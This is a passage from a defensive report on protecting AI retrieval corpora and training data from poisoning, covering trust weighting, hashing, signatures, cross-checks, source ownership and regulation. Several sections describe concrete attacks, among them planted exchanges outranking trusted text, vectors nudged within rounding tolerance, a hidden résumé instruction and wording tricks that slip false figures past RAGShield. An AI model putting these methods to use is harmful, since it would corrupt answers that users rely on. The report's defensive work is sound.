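Trust is 0 for untrusted content and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted memory outranks a user conversation if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × b / a. With the product's original weights (a = 0.60, b = 0.15), the required lead was 0.175. The planted exchanges repeated the wording of the questions and led by 0.32, so they ranked higher despite the trust bonus. Karunanidhi then ran two more tests with a = 0.45 and b = 0.35, which raised the required lead to 0.544. The table gives the share of correct answers.

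| What the untrusted content was | No trust bonus | Original weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the planted exchanges | 30% | 32% | 48% |
| Planted exchanges among many harmless, irrelevant ones | 32% | not tested | 70% |
| The correct answers themselves, with no attack | 86% | not tested | 4% |

The last row covers cases like the forum post about the water tank, where the only correct answer comes from an untrusted source. The heavier bonus pushed that answer out of the retrieved text for every question and favored trusted but irrelevant text. At the same weights in the first test, planted exchanges that an attacker had fitted to the question still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text.

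Karunanidhi concludes that a system should instead cap the share of retrieved text that comes from untrusted sources, but has not built or tested this. A cap would keep the water tank post available, but it would probably not stop an attack by itself, since a single planted text can be enough.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, measure reliability rather than assigning it. Their system, RA-RAG, puts a set of factual questions to each source separately, by having a model answer from that source's documents alone. At first all sources have an equal vote on the correct answer. The system then works out how often each source agreed with the winning answers, gives reliable sources a heavier vote, and repeats the process until the weights settle:

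r = answers that match the winning answer / questions the source answered

weight = N × r − 1, where N is the number of sources

One of their examples asks when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* begins. Of six sources, three have no answer, two give November 2018, and one gives November 2017, which is correct. A simple majority picks 2018. The two wrong sources have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and the correct one has 0.89:

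November 2018: (6 × 0.26 − 1) + (6 × 0.32 − 1) = 1.48

November 2017: 6 × 0.89 − 1 = 4.34

To save computation, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable and stops once it has found four with relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the text processed by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources without checking for relevance gave an accuracy of 68.9%. RA-RAG also beat simple majority voting when sources varied in reliability, and it remained much more accurate when more than four of nine sources were mostly false.

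The researchers created these artificial sources and set their error rates. They also tried the estimation step on real claims by two politicians and one account on X, using Google News for comparison. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, against true shares of 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. The method judged individual claims correctly about 94% of the time for the politicians and 80% for the X account, whose breaking news had fewer other reports to check against. Claims on a niche forum, such as one about coffee machines, would be harder to judge because even fewer reports would cover them.

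Weighting by votes has an advantage over a trust bonus when only one source answers a question, because that answer wins whatever its weight. This keeps the water tank post, but it would also keep a lone false post. Exclusion therefore makes sense for actions, where doing nothing is usually safe, and weighting makes sense for answers, where a user can see the source and judge it. Zhang and colleagues' test of blocking user-generated sites leaves open how much exclusion harms answers.

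### Hacked sources, farmed reputations and famous names

A tier describes a source as it was at the last review. If an intruder at the supplier or an insider with a valid key alters files after that, the files keep their old label. Measured reliability has the same problem. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked account would keep its good rating until the next update. The rating would even help the intruder, because the system would prefer the false content to correct text from lower-rated sources. Tiers therefore reduce the number of people who can do damage but increase the damage each remaining person can do. Because a trusted party can be compromised, Louck requires two, so that an attacker has to compromise both.

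An attacker can also earn a good rating with accurate content and use it later to spread a false claim. Suppose a site answers 200 test questions about coffee machines and gets all but the descaling interval right. Its reliability is 199/200, or 99.5%, so its false interval carries nearly the greatest possible weight. The Chinese Wikipedia editor who wrote fake history for a decade shows that some people have the patience for this. A tier based on write access and review is harder to manipulate than a score, because years of good posts don't change who can edit a forum. The department should be wary of promoting a source on its record alone.

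The opposite complaint is that tiers reward the already powerful. Hwang and colleagues criticise an earlier method that rated documents by their source's reputation, because reputation is no guide to obscure sources and may not match reliability. A repairer's small website may have better information about the machine than a national newspaper. The four facts behind a label help a little, since a small club with named editors and a corrections page can qualify for a higher tier than a famous site that publishes anything. But review takes money, and a lone expert has no second person to approve changes. The fairest approach for such experts is to have staff check individual items and promote those that pass.

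### When agreement is evidence

NSA and its partners consider decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" for data from a web crawl, so they prefer agreement across many sites. A crawled page has no curator to notice a malicious edit and no original version to compare it with, and its next version may be completely different. In the same guidance, they advise organisations to use authoritative sources where they can, so their objection is more about scale than principle. The support department can find out who writes to each of its 30 sources, but nobody can do that for the millions of hosts in a crawl. Almost everything in a crawl starts in tier 4, and agreement is one of the few grounds for preferring one item to another.

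How much agreement is worth depends on whether the sites could have gone wrong separately. Suppose each of three sites has a 10% chance of giving the same wrong descaling interval. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three give it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If two of them copied the third, it is still 10%, and the extra sites raise confidence without adding evidence. RA-RAG has the same problem because its first vote counts all sources equally. If most of them have copied the same error, it treats the error as correct and marks down the sources that disagree.

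Sites are independent sources for a claim if they have different owners, used different evidence and did not take the claim from one another. Identical wording or a shared misprint suggests copying. The Pravda network's many domains count as one source, and a Wikipedia article that cites one of them for a claim does not add a second. Ten honest reviewers who all relied on the first edition of the same manual are not independent either, because they will repeat its mistakes.

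Checking all this for every claim in a crawl is impossible, so a developer who follows NSA's advice can only roughly count separate owners. That may be enough to make an attack harder, but it is a poor basis for taking action. Louck's design therefore counts only parties that were trusted beforehand, so agreement among tier 4 pages, however many there are, cannot raise a claim above tier 4.

Requiring sources to agree can also exclude rare or new information. The water tank method appears in one post, so a filter that requires several sites would discard it. When the manufacturer shortens the descaling interval to two months, every fan site will still list three months at first, so the correct figure will be outnumbered. The manufacturer sets the interval, so its current manual should override any number of other sites on that question.

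## Provenance, hashes and signatures

A tier 1 label is useful only if the labeled file is the one the technical writers approved. Someone may have altered the manual on its way to the index, or put the department's name on a forgery. Cryptographic tools can detect both with near certainty, but they can't verify that the descaling interval is correct.

### What each tool proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash or digest. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 256 bits. If someone changes "three months" to "a year" in the manual, the hash changes completely, and nobody has a practical way to construct another file with the original hash. The department can record the manual's hash today and compute it again next year. If the two hashes match, the file hasn't changed. The recorded hash needs protection too,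 because an intruder who can replace both the file and its recorded hash can make them match.

The signer uses a private key to create a digital signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes, though that person may have stolen the key. NSA advises organisations to sign their original data and to have anyone who later changes it sign the new version.

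Someone with the key could still sign a rewritten manual, backdate it and delete the old one. An append-only log makes this detectable. In a simple design, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs for web-scale datasets, partly so that a compromised maintainer can't quietly give different versions to different developers. A log proves only that nobody has changed its entries since they were added, and even the first entry may have been false when it was added.

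Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a file, usually a picture or video, that record who made it and how they edited it. A photograph of a boiler may carry valid credentials that name the photographer and the editing program, even though the caption gives the wrong descaling interval. NSA and its partners warn in their guidance that this metadata alone can't establish whether content is true.

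### A hash beside every link

A dataset's maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning, the swapping of pictures behind expired domains, by hashing each picture while compiling the list and storing the hash next to the link. A developer who later downloads a file x′ from that address keeps it only if

SHA-256(x′) = the hash in the list

Suppose one link leads to a photograph of the coffee machine's control panel, and an attacker buys the domain and replaces the picture. The attacker can't change the list, so the new picture's hash doesn't match the listed one and the developer discards the picture. This stops the attack, provided the list is trustworthy and the original picture was harmless.

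Developers also have to check the hashes. Two older collections of face pictures, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. The researchers added a verification option to img2dataset, the tool behind 75% of the download requests that reached the domains they had bought.

However, the check also rejects harmless edits. If a website's owner crops the photograph or saves it at a higher resolution, its hash changes just as it would after an attack. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million pictures that its makers downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving pictures.

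A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would save many of them. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the researchers don't consider this a meaningful defence. Small differences in the wording of a text also produce very different hashes, even when the meaning is identical, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out. A fan site's copy of the manual therefore fails the check whether the site has corrected a comma or changed the interval.

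A fresh crawl has no trusted original to compare with, so a hash taken on arrival can only reveal later tampering with the saved copy. If the fan site's page contained the wrong advice to descale once a year when it was crawled, the saved copy will still pass the hash check.

Hashing also takes time when the files are large. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their software moves the work to graphics processors and ran up to 269 times as fast for models and 180 times as fast for datasets. For datasets it hashes each item separately and adds up the results:

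dataset hash = (h(item 1) + h(item 2) + … + h(item n)) mod q

The order of the items doesn't affect the sum, so developers can shuffle the data before training. They can also keep a separate sum for each supplier and subtract an item's hash when they remove that item. But the sum is complete only after the last item is added, so a check run during training reveals a mismatch only after the model has learned from the altered data.

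### Bad data with a valid signature

Some devices have no internet connection and receive new documents in signed packages. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested such packages on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer. A check of the signature and hashes rejected packages with an unknown signer, an altered passage or a mismatched index. It accepted six other bad packages, including an expired one, an older version and two signed with a key the publisher had revoked. An attacker who wants to bring back the old 30-day returns policy, for example, can resend the signed package that contained it.

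Adding checks for version numbers, expiry dates, revoked keys and compatibility stopped all nine attacks. The whole verification took about 4.5 milliseconds, while computing the vectors for the package's 950 passages on the device took almost 29 minutes.

The researchers then added 150 false passages to a package and signed it with the publisher's current key. The package passed every check. The model had previously answered 30 test questions correctly. Now it gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one. The false passages amounted to about 16% of the original package, so the test doesn't show how few would be enough.

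A package may also contain vectors that don't match its text. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes an attacker who controls the publisher's software and ships harmless text with vectors chosen to change what the search finds. Reading every passage would not reveal the attack.

The device can recompute each vector and compare it with the stored one, but rounding makes results differ slightly between computers, so it has to accept small differences. An attacker can use that tolerance to move a wrong passage ahead of the right one whenever the right passage's lead is smaller than the tolerance. Suppose a question's vector is 40 degrees from the right passage's vector and 43 degrees from a wrong one's. If the device accepts differences of up to 5 degrees, the attacker can turn the wrong passage's vector to within 38 degrees of the question's, and the wrong passage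 then ranks first.

The researchers found that a tolerance just wide enough for ordinary rounding exposed up to 5.5% of questions, some of them only because the corpus contained duplicates. A tolerance wide enough for a model that computes with coarser, 8-bit numbers exposed 98–100%. On the Raspberry Pi, the attack then cut the share of correct answers from 75% to 39%. An organisation with enough computing power can avoid the problem by discarding a supplier's vectors and computing its own.

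Hashes can also serve as an allowlist for a whole corpus. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) registered the hashes of official UK building guidance and tested a filter that withholds any passage whose source document is unregistered. The filter blocked the planted passages without checking their content. It would also block a genuine amendment that nobody had registered, and it would let through any false amendment on the register.

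The experiment also showed that text could bypass the filter. The software, LightRAG, extracts a graph of entities and relationships from the documents and gives parts of it to the model as well. The descriptions in this graph had no record of the documents they came from. When the filter withheld a legitimate but unregistered amendment, its wording still reached the model through the graph in 14 of the 16 cases that could be measured. Planted text also reached the model through the graph.

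### Why an insider's key defeats provenance

Patil (2026) argues in *RAGShield* that no provenance check alone can stop an insider with a valid key. Such a check uses only the document's record, which typically contains its source, date, hash and signature. Suppose a technical writer puts a false descaling interval in the manual and signs the file. The source is the support department, the hash matches and the signature is valid. Nothing in the record distinguishes this revision from the writer's honest ones, so a rule that accepts those must also accept this one.

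If a second person also had to sign, an attack would require two cooperating insiders or two stolen keys, but the same argument would then apply to the pair. For this reason, *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a design for stores that ingest documents continuously, does not rely on provenance alone.

Patil rewrote the paper substantially. The first version describes a five-layer system for government chatbots and tests it with 63 planted documents. In two of the insider tests, attacks succeeded for 8% and 11% of questions whether or not the system checked provenance. To catch insiders, the system compared a new document's vector with those of trusted documents, and Patil reported that this detected a change from $15,000 to $15,500. Everything that follows comes from the later version, which shows that comparing vectors misses most changes of this kind.

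### Why vectors miss a changed figure

The standard deduction is the amount of income on which a US taxpayer pays no federal income tax. If someone changes it from $15,000 to $65,000 in an official text, the cosine similarity between the vectors for the two versions is 0.9998, or an angle of about one degree. The vectors are close because both versions are about the same subject and the dollar amount is only a tiny part of what each vector represents, although it's the part that matters to the taxpayer.

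Patil examined 174 pairs of original and altered passages. The average "sensitivity gap", which measures how much more the figures changed than the vectors did, was 1,459. In a separate set of 100 pairs from real tax publications, the lowest similarity was 0.9974.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) found a related weakness in 13 embedding models. In one example, the question is who owns over 15% of a company, and the two possible answers differ only in the figure, a 20% stake or a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. MiniLM, the model Patil used, stayed close to 50% in every number format. Some newer models did better with certain formats, reaching up to 74% for decimals such as 0.8.

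### Comparing figures across sources

RAGShield extracts figures from the text and compares them directly. Hand-written patterns turn each figure into a structured claim that states what it describes, its value and its unit. The software then looks up the same claim in a register of figures from other sources. In Patil's example, three sources put the standard deduction for a single filer at $15,000 and a new passage puts it at $15,500:

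consistency = sources that agree with the new value / all sources = 0 / 3 = 0

When at least two sources cover the claim and none agrees with the new value, the software blocks the passage and gives the model a passage with the accepted figure instead. The sources can all take the figure from the same place, as when other publications repeat the deduction set by the tax authority. But an insider who can alter one publication must not be able to alter the rest. In the support department, the quick-start guide and the label on the machine could be used to check the manual's descaling interval.

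The main test used 2,742 passages from five publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The software found 2,205 figures in them, covering 199 different claims, of which 86 appeared in at least two places. Patil created 430 attacks by altering each of these 86 claims in five ways: adding $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, or lowering the value about 3% to imitate the previous year's figure.

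A second test used 100 attacks on a partly synthetic corpus of 1,012 passages and added three published defences, which Patil rebuilt from their descriptions.

| Defence | Missed in the IRS test (430 attacks) | Missed in the synthetic test (100 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing vectors only | 351 (82%) | 79 |
| RobustRAG | not tested | 88 |
| TrustRAG | not tested | 89 |
| RAGPart | not tested | 90 |
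| RAGShield | 0 | 0 |

The paper's abstract presents the 79–90% range as the result for the same attacks as the main test, but that range comes from the smaller, synthetic test. The rebuilt defences may also perform differently from the originals.

RAGShield's perfect score depends partly on how Patil designed the test. Patil generated all the attacks and targeted only claims that a second passage confirmed, leaving out the other 113. Some of the confirming passages were in other sections of the same publication, which the same insider might be able to edit. Patil also developed the patterns on the IRS texts used in the test. The early patterns identified what a figure described in only 40.5% of cases, and the final ones did so in 99.8%. Documents from another agency, or of another kind, would need new patterns.

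An attacker who knows how the patterns work can word a false figure so that they miss it. Of 139 attempts, 43 succeeded, all because the software failed to find the figure. Spelling the figure out in words worked every time, as did writing "$15.5K" or giving it as 103.3% of another amount. Patil argues that such wording also makes the model less likely to repeat the false figure. That's plausible for the percentage, but a current model would have little trouble reading "$15.5K".

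Patil ran 100 Wikipedia passages through the software and got no alarms, but this reveals little about false alarms because none of the passages contained a government figure for it to check. A genuine change in a value is harder to handle, as with any check that relies on agreement. RAGShield includes a calendar of when agencies normally announce new values, and someone must update the register when they do. A coffee machine manufacturer that revises its descaling interval has no such calendar, so a person would have to confirm the change.

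### Signing and documenting data in practice

Companies have made more progress with signing finished models than with signing data. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for model signatures that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published that year. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has also adopted the format. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) offers guidance to producers and users of signed models and describes several levels of maturity.

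These signatures let a user confirm that the weights are the ones the developer released. They don't show what data the model was trained on, so a model with a backdoor can carry a valid signature. Sigstore, the project that provides the signing tools, mentions datasets as a future extension in its article *Taming the Wild West of ML*, and a 2025 SciPy talk, *From Model to Trust*, presented a way to include them. Yet in October 2025, Gan and Ghodsi still attributed attacks on datasets and models to the lack of authenticity checks in existing machine-learning systems.

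Developers can also document their data in a bill of materials, a structured list of what went into a model. RAND includes one such format, CycloneDX, in its list of provenance tools. Sharif points out in an Internet-Draft, a proposal that isn't an official standard, that CycloneDX and a similar format called SPDX record a model's lineage but offer no cryptographic way to verify it. A supplier could therefore leave out a source without the user noticing. Even honest records can have gaps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites a review of widely used datasets that found missing or ambiguous licence and attribution information.

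Researchers are working on ways to prove that a model was trained only on its declared data. The developer would publish a cryptographic commitment to the dataset before training, then prove that every weight update used only data from it. A customer could then verify that the support model had learned only from the declared edition of the manual, though any mistake in that edition would still be in the model.

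## Ownership of sources and the duties of those who ingest data

Signatures and cross-checks still leave some decisions to people. If the manufacturer revises the descaling interval, the source owner has to confirm that the change is genuine, and if a thief obtains a supplier's signing key, the owner has to stop accepting that supplier's files. The owner answers for the decision to use the source and for what the company does when something goes wrong with it, but doesn't vouch for every item, which would be impossible for a busy forum.

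### What an owner does

Before the first document arrives, the source's future owner finds out who can write to the source and what it offers that existing sources lack. A customer forum, for example, may have repair tips missing from the manual, but anyone can post on it. The owner then proposes a trust tier for the source. Someone outside the team should confirm the tier, because a team that wants to use a source has a reason to rate it generously.

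Once the source is in use, the owner watches for changes in how it is run as well as in what it contains. A forum may lose its moderators, or a supplier may hand its catalogue to a contractor. Either change may mean the source belongs in a lower tier, even though existing documents stay the same and a check of incoming items may show nothing unusual.

When an alert arrives, the owner decides whether to suspend the source while someone investigates. The owner, or a deputy during holidays, needs the power to do this immediately, without asking permission. Suspending the forum by mistake leaves the chatbot unable to answer a few questions for a day, which is usually less harmful than a day of wrong advice.

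Eventually the owner retires the source. Disconnecting it stops new documents from arriving but leaves the old ones in the index, so the owner must also have those withdrawn. The source's entry in the register, the company's list of everything that feeds its stores, should stay there marked as retired, because staff may later need to know what the source contributed. An invented entry for the forum might look like this:

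| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Customer forum, coffee machine section |
| Feeds | The support chatbot's retrieval corpus; no training store |
| Owner and deputy | Ana Keller, head of online community; the service manager |
| Reason for use | Repair tips that the manual lacks |
| Who can write | Anyone with a forum account |
| Tier and permitted uses | Tier 4: retrieval with a warning where higher tiers have no answer; no fine-tuning, no actions |
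| Normal volume | 40–90 posts a night; alert the owner above 200 |
| Last and next review | 1 December 2026; 4 January 2027 |
| How to suspend | Switch off the forum connector; hide all chunks with source number 07 |
| Retire if | The forum closes, or nobody takes over as owner within 14 days |

FS-ISAC's *Data Governance and Generative AI* (2025), guidance for financial firms, makes a similar inventory of data lineage the third of its eight steps. A spreadsheet is enough for 30 sources, but it can't stop anyone from connecting an unlisted one. A central gateway can enforce the inventory by rejecting data from any source without a current entry.

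### How sources lose their owners

Most owners don't resign from a source; they change jobs and nobody updates the register. Suppose that each year 15% of owners leave or move to another department. After two years, the share of sources that have lost their original owner is

1 − 0.85² ≈ 28%

or about eight of the support department's 30. Alerts about those sources may go to a mailbox that nobody reads. The company can catch this by comparing the register with its staff list every week and suspending any source that has no new owner by the deadline. If people still need the source, they will complain, and one of them may agree to take it on.

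Connectors create sources that never had an owner. An employee who links a shared drive to the index approves the folders that exist that day and, probably without realising it, every folder that colleagues add later. If the connector runs under its own account, it will keep working after the employee leaves. The register should list the folders a connector may read, so that each new folder needs separate approval.

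A company that uses a public dataset needs its own owner for that dataset, because there may be nobody outside the company to hold responsible. The maintainers of LAION-400M, for example, can answer for their list of links but not for what the linked sites now show. NSA and its partners want curators to download the data again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed, but this works only while a curator is still active. The company's owner can't correct the dataset but can keep to one verified version, follow reports of problems and end the company's use of the dataset.

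### Central or local ownership

A central data team could own every source, or each business unit could own the sources it knows. A central team applies the same standards everywhere and has no stake in getting a particular source approved. But it lacks the specialist knowledge to check details such as whether a machine should be descaled every three months, and if its approvals take weeks, other teams will be tempted to bypass it.

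The support department knows the machines and will notice a wrong interval sooner. It also wants its chatbot to answer as many questions as possible, so it may be slow to suspend a useful forum. Two units may rate the same website differently, and if both use it, each may assume the other is watching it.

The unit that knows the subject should own the source, while a central team should keep the register, confirm the tiers and be able to suspend any source if its owner doesn't respond. If several units share a source, the central team picks one of them as owner. This arrangement duplicates some effort and causes occasional arguments, and a company with a single AI system and a handful of sources can do without it.

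### The 2025 information sheet

In May 2025, NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their partners published *AI Data Security*, an information sheet that covers the handling of datasets from arrival to use in training. The sheet recommends that a company check a dataset before ingestion and sign it on arrival, which gives staff a fixed version to compare with later ones. The company should then keep the data in a signed, append-only database and record every lasting change, even a cropped picture, as a new entry. Before each training run, staff should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

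NSA acknowledges that a company may have to delete material that is no longer relevant, which is awkward in a database designed to keep everything. The company could keep a record that the old returns policy existed but remove its text from the index.

Later experiments cast doubt on NSA's suggestion to add clean training data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Extra clean data made little difference in backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, and it strengthened the attack in those by Clarke and colleagues. More clean data may still help against a false descaling interval, because accurate pages contradict it.

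### Can developers do without web-crawled data?

NSA advises organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled datasets to avoid them, and most of the intended readers can easily follow this advice. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. In the notice announcing it, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to apply it. Few of them need to train a language model from scratch, and those that fine-tune one can use their own documents.

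A developer of large models depends on web pages, and people can't check them one by one. At ten seconds each, reading the 9.7 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers kept would take

9.7 billion × 10 seconds ≈ 27 million hours

or about 16,000 people working full time for a year, and ten seconds is too short to notice most false claims.

The NSA expects developers of foundation models, the general models on which others build, to make every effort to filter out malicious and inaccurate data. But it calls the task "a best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods. A large developer can meet this standard with automatic filters, tests of how well they work and good records of where the data came from.

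The advice is hardest for small developers to follow. A strict reading would have ruled out a project like OPEN-1B, which relied largely on other people's filtering. Small developers could instead build on someone else's foundation model, but that model was probably trained on data from the open web too, and they would have to rely on checks by a developer whose work they can't inspect.

### What a supplier's certificate is worth

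NSA says that buyers should strongly consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to formally certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate proves little, because it covers only compromised data that the supplier knows about. A developer with 250 planted documents in its training store could sign truthfully if nobody had noticed them.

The NSA asks more of dataset curators, who should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset is free of malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. The curator of 400 million image links could hardly certify that with confidence, and the certification wouldn't cover images swapped after publication.

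A certificate is more informative if it describes what the supplier did. NSA suggests that curators and model developers attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results. The coffee machine manufacturer could ask its parts supplier who can edit the catalogue, how the supplier checks changes and how quickly it will report a break-in. A quick report is especially valuable because the owner learns from it when to suspend the source and which deliveries to withdraw.

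### Advice from OWASP and NIST

OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security, announced a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026). Data and model poisoning ranks fifth, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings rank ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Both fell one place from the 2025 list.

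This doesn't show that poisoning has become less dangerous. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), practitioners' votes determine three-quarters of the ranking, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases determine the rest. A poisoned training store may never appear in such a database, because its developer may never discover the poisoning. The 2026 poisoning entry also covers the subversion of fine-tuning, while the vector entry's scope is unchanged.

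OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) advises developers to track where data came from and how they transformed it, vet data vendors, and keep earlier versions of datasets to detect manipulation. It also recommends storing information from users in a vector database, where staff can change it without retraining the model.

For vector stores, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025) recommends accepting data "only from trusted and verified sources". A company can't always follow this literally, as one of OWASP's own examples shows. In it, a job applicant hides an instruction to recommend the candidate in white text on a résumé's white background. A recruiter has to accept résumés from strangers, so the example's remedy is to use software that detects hidden text and to validate every document before it enters the corpus. The owner of such a source is responsible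 for those checks rather than for the applicants.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, divides the life of an AI system into six stages, from planning to monitoring. NSA uses these stages to organise its advice on data and refers readers to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, for the rest. An appendix to the 2026 OWASP list maps its ten risks to the framework and to NIST's AI 600-1. A company that already works with NIST's documents can therefore add source ownership to its existing programme.

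The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how to manage AI responsibly within an organisation, but OWASP's *General controls* notes that the standard doesn't explain how to track data lineage. A company could follow the standard and still be unable to find every chunk that came from the fan site.

### The ETSI standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body for telecommunications, comes closer to requiring an owner. It assigns duties to data custodians, who control data permissions and data integrity. A custodian can be a person or a whole company, and one system can have several. The standard doesn't require a named person for each source or give anyone the specific power to suspend a source.

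ETSI requires ("shall") developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It recommends ("should") that they record at least the source, such as the address of each page, and the date and time they obtained it. If the fan site began altering its manual in March, a developer needs both the source and the date to find the affected copies. A developer could meet the requirement with a much vaguer description and still be unable to find those copies.

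The standard also requires an inventory of assets and their connections, and data checks during model design. Developers must repeat the checks when they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. These requirements fit training better than retrieval. ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack on training datasets, and the standard does not explicitly require anyone to check each document before it enters a retrieval corpus.

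Nobody has to follow the standard unless a law or a contract requires it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation, but a buyer can still write the standard into a contract. Under the standard, a developer that works with an outside provider must carry out a due diligence assessment and should ensure that the provider follows it too.

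### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main rules on data apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The rules are therefore likely to cover a résumé screener but not a chatbot that explains how to descale a coffee machine.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for managing training, validation and testing data. These practices must cover how developers collect the data, where it comes from and how they prepare it, including labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. That wording allows for honest mistakes and doesn't require a check of each item. The article doesn't mention documents that a system retrieves after training.

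Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also requires developers to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate, and here too, poisoning means manipulating the training data. The broader duty to withstand attacks may still cover a document planted in a retrieval corpus, because the document changes the system's outputs.

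These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use, as National Law Review reports. Systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. According to its text (Council of the European Union, 2026), the amendment delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

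A company that has lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For example, a résumé screener first sold in November 2027 could remain on sale for years without meeting Article 10.

Developers of general-purpose models already have a separate duty to publish a summary of the content they used for training. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries describe broad kinds of source, so they help outsiders see whether a developer used a web crawl but not whether it used a particular page.

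None of the texts in the table requires a named person who can suspend a source, so a company that wants one has to create the role itself.

| Text | Source list | Owner | Checks before admission | Traceability | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners | Recommends tracking origins | No | Recommended | Recommended | No |
| OWASP, 2025 entries | Recommends tracking origins | No | Recommended | Recommended | No |
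| ETSI | Requires an inventory of assets | Data custodian, who may be a whole company | Required when designing or revising a model | Origin required; page address and date recommended | Only through a contract or another rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Requires practices covering the origin of data | No | Requires data as free of errors as possible, with no set check for each item | Covers origin and preparation, with no duty to trace each item | Yes, for high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

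## The central ingestion gateway

Only the ingestion gateway can write to the support chatbot's index, so it can stop an employee from connecting a source that isn't on the register. The register can't do this by itself.

### A check on every path

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a legitimate user might write a program to reach other people's secrets. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data or a program against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to test completely.

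A Honeywell computer of the time had a check that didn't always run. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off. Even if the operating system counted as the check, its 200,000–300,000 instructions were too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it.

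Anderson concluded that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same conditions. In the support department, that would apply to an administrator's bulk-upload script or a connector that writes straight to the index.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the principle complete mediation and extended it from normal use to start-up, recovery and maintenance. For example, if staff restore last month's backup of the index, the old returns policy comes back unless the restored items also pass through the gateway. They also advised caution about reusing earlier check results. A source may have lost its owner since yesterday, so the gateway has to check the register for every item.

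Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes a protected subsystem as a set of programs whose data other programs can reach only through designated entry points. An index becomes a protected subsystem if only the gateway has the password for writing to it. If teams' old passwords still work, they can bypass the gateway even after being told to use it.

Unlike a reference monitor, which looks up permissions in a list, a gateway has no list that shows whether every sentence in a document is true. It can therefore guarantee that each item went through every check, but not that the checks found every fault.

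Keeping the gateway small is also difficult, because the programs that convert and examine files are large. The company can split the work so that the large programs examine files but can't write to the store, while one small program holds the password to the store and confirms that all the required check results are present. A faulty converter could still pass on the wrong text, but it couldn't add an item that had skipped the checks.

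### From arrival to decision

The gateway takes each item through nine steps:

1. Look up the source and its owner in the register.
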